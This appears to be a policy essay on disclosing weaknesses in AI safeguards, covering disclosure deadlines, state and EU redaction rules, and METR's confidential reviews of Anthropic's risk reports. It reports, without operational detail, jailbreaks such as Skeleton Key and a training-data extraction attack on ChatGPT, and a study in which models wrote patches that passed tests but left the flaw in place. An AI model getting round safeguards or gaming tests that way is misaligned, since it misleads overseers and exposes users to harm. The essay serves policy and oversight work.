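| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

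Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some are probably false alarms. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next five months, the share patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to about 4,460.

The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the detailed ledger behind these totals, 15 more than in September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had looked into 34 by early November, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

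KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these numbers, accepts part of the criticism but argues that VulnCheck misread some of Anthropic's figures. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Even by Anthropic's more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before a flaw is disclosed from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so 90 days of secrecy is no longer realistic. Google's Project Zero will also shorten its deadline, to 60 days starting in February 2027 and 30 days starting in January 2028, according to Arghire's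 *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

The ledger provides some evidence for this argument. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in September and 1,670 in November, and thinks other people are finding flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Part of the increase may be due to Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches.

Anthropic also expects AI to speed up repairs, but that is less certain. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models may do better, but a shorter deadline gives maintainers less time to catch such mistakes.

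In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still secret after its own 90-day deadline, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

One feature of the ledger would suit AI safeguard reports well. Before Anthropic contacts a maintainer, it publishes a hash of the finding, a string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but changing a single word of the text would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them. An AI developer could likewise publish a hash of its complete safeguard report alongside the redacted version. The hash could show that the developer didn't rewrite the report afterwards, but not that the report was honest or complete.

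### What governments have added

Executive Order 14409, which also created the classified tests of AI models, required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle in July 2026, and companies take part voluntarily. Under the order, published in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse should stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find and help distribute patches.

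Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At its launch, the administration hadn't named the agency that would run it day to day or explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The lack of detail on data protection is serious because a central list of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for thieves. Muncaster (2026) reports in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the programme is believed to rely on an existing CERT/CC platform. He also quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objected that "coordination does not create the engineers" needed to install the fixes.

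From September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The response team can delay passing the report to other countries if wider circulation would create a security risk.

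These deadlines are for telling the authorities, and they start before anyone has a patch. Separating reporting from publication is useful for AI because a regulator can learn about a weakness long before it is safe to publish. But it isn't clear that the Act covers a jailbreak. It applies to products such as software and connected devices, and to online services mainly when those products depend on them. Someone who misuses a chatbot through its website may not be exploiting a flaw in the Act's sense.

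### Where to report a weakness in an AI model

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a disclosure system designed for general-purpose AI. Their definition of a flaw goes beyond security to include safety problems and other undesirable effects. They recommend three changes:

- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing.
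- Developers should accept reports about many kinds of flaw, and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.
- A coordination centre should pass reports to every developer and organisation a flaw might affect.

The legal promise matters because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing needed to find a safeguard weakness, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting that she broke them. The proposed centre would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software.

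Developers' reporting channels are uneven. Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks and promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to evaluate good-faith reports promptly. People in countries under US sanctions aren't eligible, although one of them might find a serious flaw. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, but participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings. Google's reward programme for AI security flaws, launched that October, excluded jailbreaks and directed people to the feedback tools in Google's products.

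Anthropic's 30-day deadline doesn't help here either, because it applies to flaws that Anthropic finds in other companies' software and generally not to flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's. The company may have good reasons for the separate policy, but the argument about rediscovery applies equally to both kinds of flaw.

Excluding jailbreaks could lead researchers to publish working methods for misusing a model. Project Zero publishes the details of a reported flaw straight away when a software company decides that it isn't a security problem and won't fix it, and a researcher could treat a rejected jailbreak report the same way.

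Outside researchers have already used embargoes for flaws in AI models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way past the training that normally kept ChatGPT from repeating memorised text, some of which contained personal details. The researchers discovered the weakness on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28.

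The researchers explained that OpenAI could easily block the request they had used, but the model would still have memorised the text, and someone might find another way to extract it. The 90-day embargo gave OpenAI time to deal with one method but not to repair the flaw completely, and perhaps nobody knew how to do that.

### What complicates a deadline

Repairs to AI safeguards are often partial. A software patch can sometimes close a flaw completely, but retraining a classifier usually just makes a jailbreak work less often. Suppose a repair cuts a method's success rate from 60 percent to 3 percent. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times after the repair still has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the person's account after five tries, that chance falls to about 14 percent.

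When a developer says it has fixed the weakness, it needs to state how often the reported method still works and how many attempts a user can make before the developer notices. It should also test variations on the method, because these might still work if it has blocked only the reported wording. If the developer chooses the test and the pass mark itself, it can end the embargo countdown whenever it likes by declaring the weakness fixed.

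A weakness may also affect several developers at once. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a New Type of Generative AI Jailbreak Technique*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, describes one. In spring 2024, Microsoft tested models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere and found weaknesses in all of them. It shared the findings with other developers before publishing in June.

If one developer repairs such a weakness in a week and publishes the details, it exposes the other five, but if everyone waits for the slowest, that company in effect sets the deadline. Anthropic addresses the equivalent problem in software by trying to warn every affected project before it publishes a widespread flaw. Warning more projects also increases the risk of a leak, as Meltdown showed.

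Someone also has to choose who receives the early warning. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This gives the largest American developers a quick way to warn each other. A small start-up or a Chinese developer outside the group could be left without early warning, as DigitalOcean was in January 2018, although its users could do just as much harm with the same jailbreak.

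Models with publicly released weights are the hardest case. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version. Meta's model in the Microsoft tests was of this kind. The developer of such a model can release a safer version and warn companies that offer the old one online, which can add their own filters. But it can't recall the copies people already have, so a rule that allowed publication only after a complete repair would keep the weakness secret forever. Publishing the method at a deadline would help people misuse those copies for as long as anyone ran them.

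### Fixed deadlines or release after repair?

The main argument for a fixed deadline is that companies repaired flaws slowly when Google let them choose the date. An AI developer also has reasons to delay, since tighter safeguards cost money and wrongly block more customers. Secrecy may also protect less than the developer thinks. The ledger covers only software, but if models are getting better at finding software flaws, they may be getting better at finding jailbreaks too.

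A developer that runs its own model can also repair it for every user at once, whereas the owner of a video player has to install an update. Anthropic's plans for adjusting its classifiers often allow one to ten days. For models that their developers run, a 90-day limit for a first repair looks generous.

The case for waiting to publish a flaw until it is fixed is stronger for AI safeguards than for most software. Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers little in the short term, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill. Someone with that skill could usually find another flaw anyway. A jailbreak may not require such skill, because it can be text that anyone can copy, and the people a safeguard is meant to stop are often those with the least expertise.

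Software flaws and safeguard flaws also differ in whether the people at risk can protect themselves. A hospital that learns its software has an unpatched flaw can disconnect a server or watch for intruders. People who might be harmed by a weapon built with a chatbot's help can't do anything with the news that the chatbot's classifier has a gap, so early publication would mostly inform people who could misuse the information.

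I don't think either rule works if it treats disclosure as a single event. Project Zero already separates its early notice from the technical details, and AI developers could do the same. At a fixed deadline, a developer would have to publish that a weakness exists, how serious it is, when the developer received the report and how far the repair has progressed. The attack method would stay secret until the repair passed a test set by someone other than the developer. For models whose weights have been released, the method might stay secret indefinitely.

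This would give up some of the pressure that makes Project Zero's deadline effective, because a developer could miss the deadline without the method being published. A public list of late repairs might not be enough to make developers repair flaws on time, since Google still had five overdue flaws on Project Zero's list. A regulator that could read the method in private would need some power to act when the deadline passed, such as requiring the developer to restrict the affected model until it had made the repair.

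## What may AI developers already withhold, and from whom?

A regulator can't act on an unrepaired weakness it doesn't know about. American state laws mostly let developers decide whether to tell the regulator. Developers can cut sensitive passages from what they publish and usually don't have to send the state the full version. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers give the regulator the whole report. Anthropic has promised to show outsiders its redacted passages in some circumstances.

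To compare these rules, suppose a developer records in an internal safeguard report that its classifier blocks most dangerous biology requests but misses 8 percent of those written in a particular format. An attacker would want to know the format, while the public has more reason to care about the 8 percent.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results.

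A developer may redact these documents only where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

This is better than a general note at the front of a report because readers should be able to tell a commercial redaction from a security one. In the example, the developer could publish the 8 percent and say that it had removed the format for public safety.

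But the developer can probably avoid mentioning the finding at all. The transparency report only has to contain summaries, and leaving something out of a summary isn't a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to mark or justify the omission. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A summary claiming that the classifier works equally well on every format would be hard to defend, but one that gave only the overall score might be lawful.

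California also has a confidential channel. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know. Martinez, writing in the American University Business Law Review, points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers can still limit what they disclose to the office, because they write the summaries and decide how much detail to include.

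Neither the confidential summaries nor the incident reports to the state would normally reveal the weak classifier. The summaries cover a company's own use of its models, while the classifier is meant to stop misuse by customers. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the definition covers actual harm and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, so a gap that nobody has exploited doesn't qualify. State officials will therefore usually read the same redacted pages as everyone else about safeguards against public misuse.

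If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A judge could then decide whether a redaction was necessary. A researcher who doubts a redaction can only complain to the Attorney General, who doesn't automatically receive the full text either.

An employee might supply the missing evidence. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred and report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It covers people at private companies, unlike the law that the air marshal Robert MacLean relied on, but it doesn't protect them if they tell a reporter, as he did.

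California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law, with no end date. The Legislature justified this with a general finding that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The finding applies to whole types of document, as with nuclear Safeguards Information.

From January 2027, the public will get an annual report on incidents that combines the figures and omits the companies' names, and SB 53 sets no date for releasing those names. California may also pass incident reports to the federal government, but the state's disclosure exemption wouldn't protect a federal agency's copy from a FOIA request.

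### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the duty to justify each redaction and the five-year retention period. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use.

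The New York office has somewhat more control than its Californian counterpart. Developers need its agreement to submit summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, and it can share both the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. New York also requires developers to describe their risk management "in detail", which California doesn't. This requirement could matter as much as the redaction clause, because a developer that writes vaguely has little to redact.

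The original bill would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted version of a developer's safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law's sections on transparency and reporting give the new office no equivalent right. The office can make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it might try to restore the access by regulation. A developer could object that lawmakers deliberately dropped the access from the bill.

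The public records exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers developers' reports of internal-use risk under section 1421, but the requirement to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption as lawmakers intended, but a requester could argue that it doesn't cover these reports.

Illinois added an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. The act's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State agencies will receive confidential material much like what California's agencies receive. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists regular summaries of risks from internal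 use and incident reports within 72 hours.

Under Illinois SB 315, an AI developer's auditor may see much more than the state does. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments, developers publish a redacted audit report within 30 days and also send a report to the state. It is unclear from the summary whether the state's copy is redacted too. If it is, the auditor could be the only outsider who has read the evidence.

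Even an auditor with full access might not object to the weak classifier. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on the developer's compliance, so an auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised without deciding whether an 8 percent miss rate was acceptable.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the risk that a model helps people make biological weapons. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request documents from companies whether or not they have signed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been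 able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, describe the safeguards and their limitations, and include random samples of the model's answers in tests. It must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators.

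The developer may not redact this report unless a national security law requires it to. The AI Office should therefore learn about the classifier's weakness, and it can ask for the format if the report omits it. An American company might still have to withhold anything the US government had classified, such as the results of the NSA's model tests.

The public gets much less than the regulator. The developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require the developer to mark or justify each removal. The public may therefore know less about what is missing under the code than under SB 53, even though the EU regulator knows far more than California's.

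Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep the information they receive confidential. The duty protects trade secrets, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. This limits the damage from a leak, but officials may destroy their copy without ever publishing it.

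A journalist can still request the Commission's copy under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. If the only objection is commercial, it must consider whether an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A journalist who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court. The law normally limits these exceptions to 30 years, which is too long to be much of a limit for AI models, and commercial secrecy can last longer.

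### What companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed company rule on redaction considered here. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, covers the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company aims to minimize redactions and names legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for them.

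These grounds are broader than California's. Legal compliance includes honoring contracts with other companies, and the listed grounds are only examples. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to explain it briefly, but warns that many explanations will be very general.

California's stricter list may not apply to these reports. SB 53 limits redactions only in documents that a developer publishes to comply with it. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If it publishes a Risk Report voluntarily, it could remove a passage for a reason that isn't on SB 53's list, although it still couldn't mislead the public about catastrophic risk. If the policy is separate from the compliance frameworks, California may also be unable to enforce the policy's promises about redaction, even though SB 53 penalises large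 developers that break the framework they publish under the law.

Inside the company, at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions. All staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the report. These internal readers are a useful check because they can tell whether the public version leaves out something important, and employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. But these readers work for the company, and many may own shares in it.

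Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would need to judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees the policy), the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions meet this standard.

"Highly capable" refers to a model's ability to automate AI research. A model meets the test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of such automation. Skill with biological weapons doesn't count, so Anthropic could redact most of a chapter on biological misuse without triggering a mandatory review, as long as no model in the report met the test. Once one does, the review has to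 cover every section, including the one on misuse.

The trust can fill this gap by requesting a public or private review at any time, a power it gained in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). It must also approve the choice of reviewers, who need relevant expertise. The reviewers, their superiors and their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic excludes teams that depend entirely on the continued business of companies like itself.

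In a mandatory review, reviewers see everything in a report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic's policy expressly forbids withholding a passage from them merely because it is sensitive or might leak. But Anthropic can divide a report among several specialists, so each may read only part of it.

Anthropic asks reviewers to publish comments within 30 days on its reasoning and redactions, including whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the company. A reviewer could write that Anthropic was wrong to hide a weakness in its classifier, but couldn't reveal the format or restore the passage. The review starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, so it may come too late to affect a decision to release a model. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish reviews before the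 board and the trust consider the report.

OpenAI's written rule is much shorter. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises information about test results and, for models with dangerous capabilities, about safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can request a summary of the results, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. The framework provides for outside testing in some cases, but heavy redaction doesn't trigger a review.

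### Who decides, and for how long

| Rule | Outsiders who read more than the public | Who chooses what to remove | Who can overrule that choice | End date for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State officials, mainly on internal use and incidents | Developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State officials, on the same subjects | Developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues | None |
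| SB 315 (Illinois) | State officials, on the same subjects; an auditor from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably a court, if the Attorney General sues | Probably none |
| EU code and AI Act | AI Office, which receives the model report | Developer, for the public summary | No direct procedure, though the Commission can release its own copy on request | None for the developer's summary |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Outside reviewers, in some cases | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | None |
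| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Outside testers, in some cases | OpenAI | Nobody outside the company | None |

The entries for Illinois are partly inferred from the other two states' laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as based substantially on those laws and borrowing many of their core obligations.

The last column is the most worrying because these rules don't require the developer to publish the format it removed, even if it retrains its classifier in two weeks. Power grid labels at least lapse after five years unless officials renew them. In California and New York, a developer may instead destroy the full text after five years, and neither law specifies when that period starts. Anthropic's regular reports would be a convenient place to restore passages that no longer need protection, but its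 policy doesn't require this.

### Changes under discussion

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published on November 10, 2026, is the most detailed study of how to apply SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer of the study, which was written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The study treats this as a way to learn about the risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules.

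The study recommends that California strengthen the organisations that test and assess AI systems, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The choices it identifies as most important include which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

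These priorities are sensible, but the redaction rules make it difficult for officials to verify developers' claims. An official can't verify a claim about the classifier if the developer left the evidence out of a summary and never sent it to the state. More detailed frameworks would help, as would widening the definition of an incident to include serious weaknesses found before anyone exploits them.

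California's government has proposed going further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published eight days after the Carnegie study, recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. None of these proposals is law yet, but the state has enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

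With mandatory testing, outsiders could find the weak classifier themselves instead of relying on the developer's summary. The announcement leaves open whether these testers would have to give the state their full findings, and whether a developer could redact what the testers publish.

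## Can reviewers with confidential access stand in for the public?

Some outsiders already read material that AI companies keep from the public and from most state officials. The companies grant this access voluntarily and largely set its terms. If these reviewers are competent and free to speak, other people might be able to rely on their judgement, much as shareholders rely on an auditor.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, has published several reviews of this kind. Most of them cover risks other than misuse, so they show more about how confidential review works than about AI safeguards.

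### A survey of 16 employees

In spring 2026 METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the unpublished evidence it used. Anthropic supplied an internal review of the section, some results from its monitoring of research speed, the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants. METR also used material from its earlier review of a report on sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) says it read five passages for that earlier review that Anthropic had removed from the public version of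 the report.

The survey's most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. Five employees didn't choose that answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

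METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) published its original criticism with an updated review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct its description of the survey. An ordinary reader could have objected that the survey's sample of 16 people was small, but couldn't have found the missing answer.

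METR tried to point out where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. For example, it attributed the survey's wording to private correspondence and noted that it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) went further by comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts, and found the redactions justified on balance.

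Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the 2026 review but did neither. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto.

### When the best evidence is missing

In the next, harder test, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

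Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reason could be commercial, because Anthropic would lose business if rivals caught up, or it could be safety, if faster progress everywhere makes AI more dangerous. Neither reason has much to do with stopping someone from getting around a safeguard.

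Readers can still check part of the main estimate. On Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate is close to 1.9, so the hidden evidence apparently didn't move it far from the benchmark result.

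It is much harder to check why progress sped up or whether it will continue. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That inference may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

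METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more useful than a general note about confidentiality because it shows readers which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can rely on such a statement only because METR is free to publish the opposite, as it did in November.

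METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

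The distinction mattered because a doubling of AI progress is one of the tests in Anthropic's policy for when heavy redactions require an outside review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence for confidential review, because someone who read only the public version would have seen a clear "not yet" and had no way to know how close the judgment was.

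### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access became more formal in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

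Anthropic chose METR and set the criteria for evaluators. Evaluators need expertise and financial independence, as do the outside reviewers in Anthropic's scaling policy. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

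Giving up the veto was a real concession. METR's review of another section of the August report, published five days after the announcement, was still done under the old terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. The November assessment shows, however, that a company can give up its veto and still withhold most of the best evidence from readers.

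OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay would make sense for an unrepaired jailbreak, for the same reasons as an embargo on a software flaw. A delay is harder to justify for a judgement about a model's overall risk, because the developer may have released a newer model by the time anyone can read the judgement. The agreed scope of the assessment could matter more than either power, because an assessor whom OpenAI asks to study deception may never look at the filters for biology questions.

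### Who has checked the misuse safeguards?

Few of the published reviews cover misuse safeguards. METR's review of the February report left out both sections on chemical and biological weapons. The outside tests that OpenAI describes for GPT-5 covered areas such as long periods of independent work, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. They mainly measured what the model could do, which a developer needs to know before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, but they don't show whether the safeguards work.

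In 2024 two government bodies, now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They also tested its biology, cyber and software development capabilities, and each institute ran its own tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks and used an automated grader to judge the answers. In most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

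That finding was clear, and publishing it gave attackers little help because the jailbreaks were already public. But it is two years old and predates the classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 safeguard report. The same two bodies later ran tests that drew on Anthropic's confidential documents. Those tests were probably closer to what a safeguard report needs, but the public learned about them largely from Anthropic.

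None of these reviews assessed a complete safeguard report, from the description of the attacker to the conclusion that the protection is sufficient. A good test can show that a classifier misses some requests, but someone still has to decide whether the developer was right to accept those misses.

### What a reviewer would need to see

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. They wrote mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities, but their levels also cover information about safeguards.

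| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal data ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | See all of its internal data and retrain it ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

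The information reviewers get about safeguards can range from a list of the measures in place to the thresholds that trigger them and details of the classifiers. Suppose a developer's classifier misses 8 percent of dangerous biology requests written in a particular format. A reviewer with only the list knows that a classifier exists and has to find the format by trial and error. If she also has the classifier's details and the developer's test results, she can start with that format and spend her time judging whether 8 percent is acceptable.

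A reviewer may not need the model's internal data to test its safeguards. A developer can give her black-box access to two versions of the model, one with its classifiers switched on and one with them off. She can then put the same questions to both and count how many dangerous answers the classifiers stop. For a safeguard report, the most useful combination may therefore be black-box access to the model and comprehensive information about its defences. Charnock and colleagues discuss access and information separately before combining them into levels, so a developer could offer limited access with detailed information.

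Reviewers also need enough time. The paper notes that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas its longest category of access is more than 20 business days. A reviewer with a few days can run tests she has already prepared, but she will struggle to design new ones for an unfamiliar classifier or repeat a test whose result looks wrong.

More access also means more people who could leak a secret. A reviewer who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures such as accounts that expire automatically, records of which files each reviewer opened, and rooms where reviewers can read documents on site.

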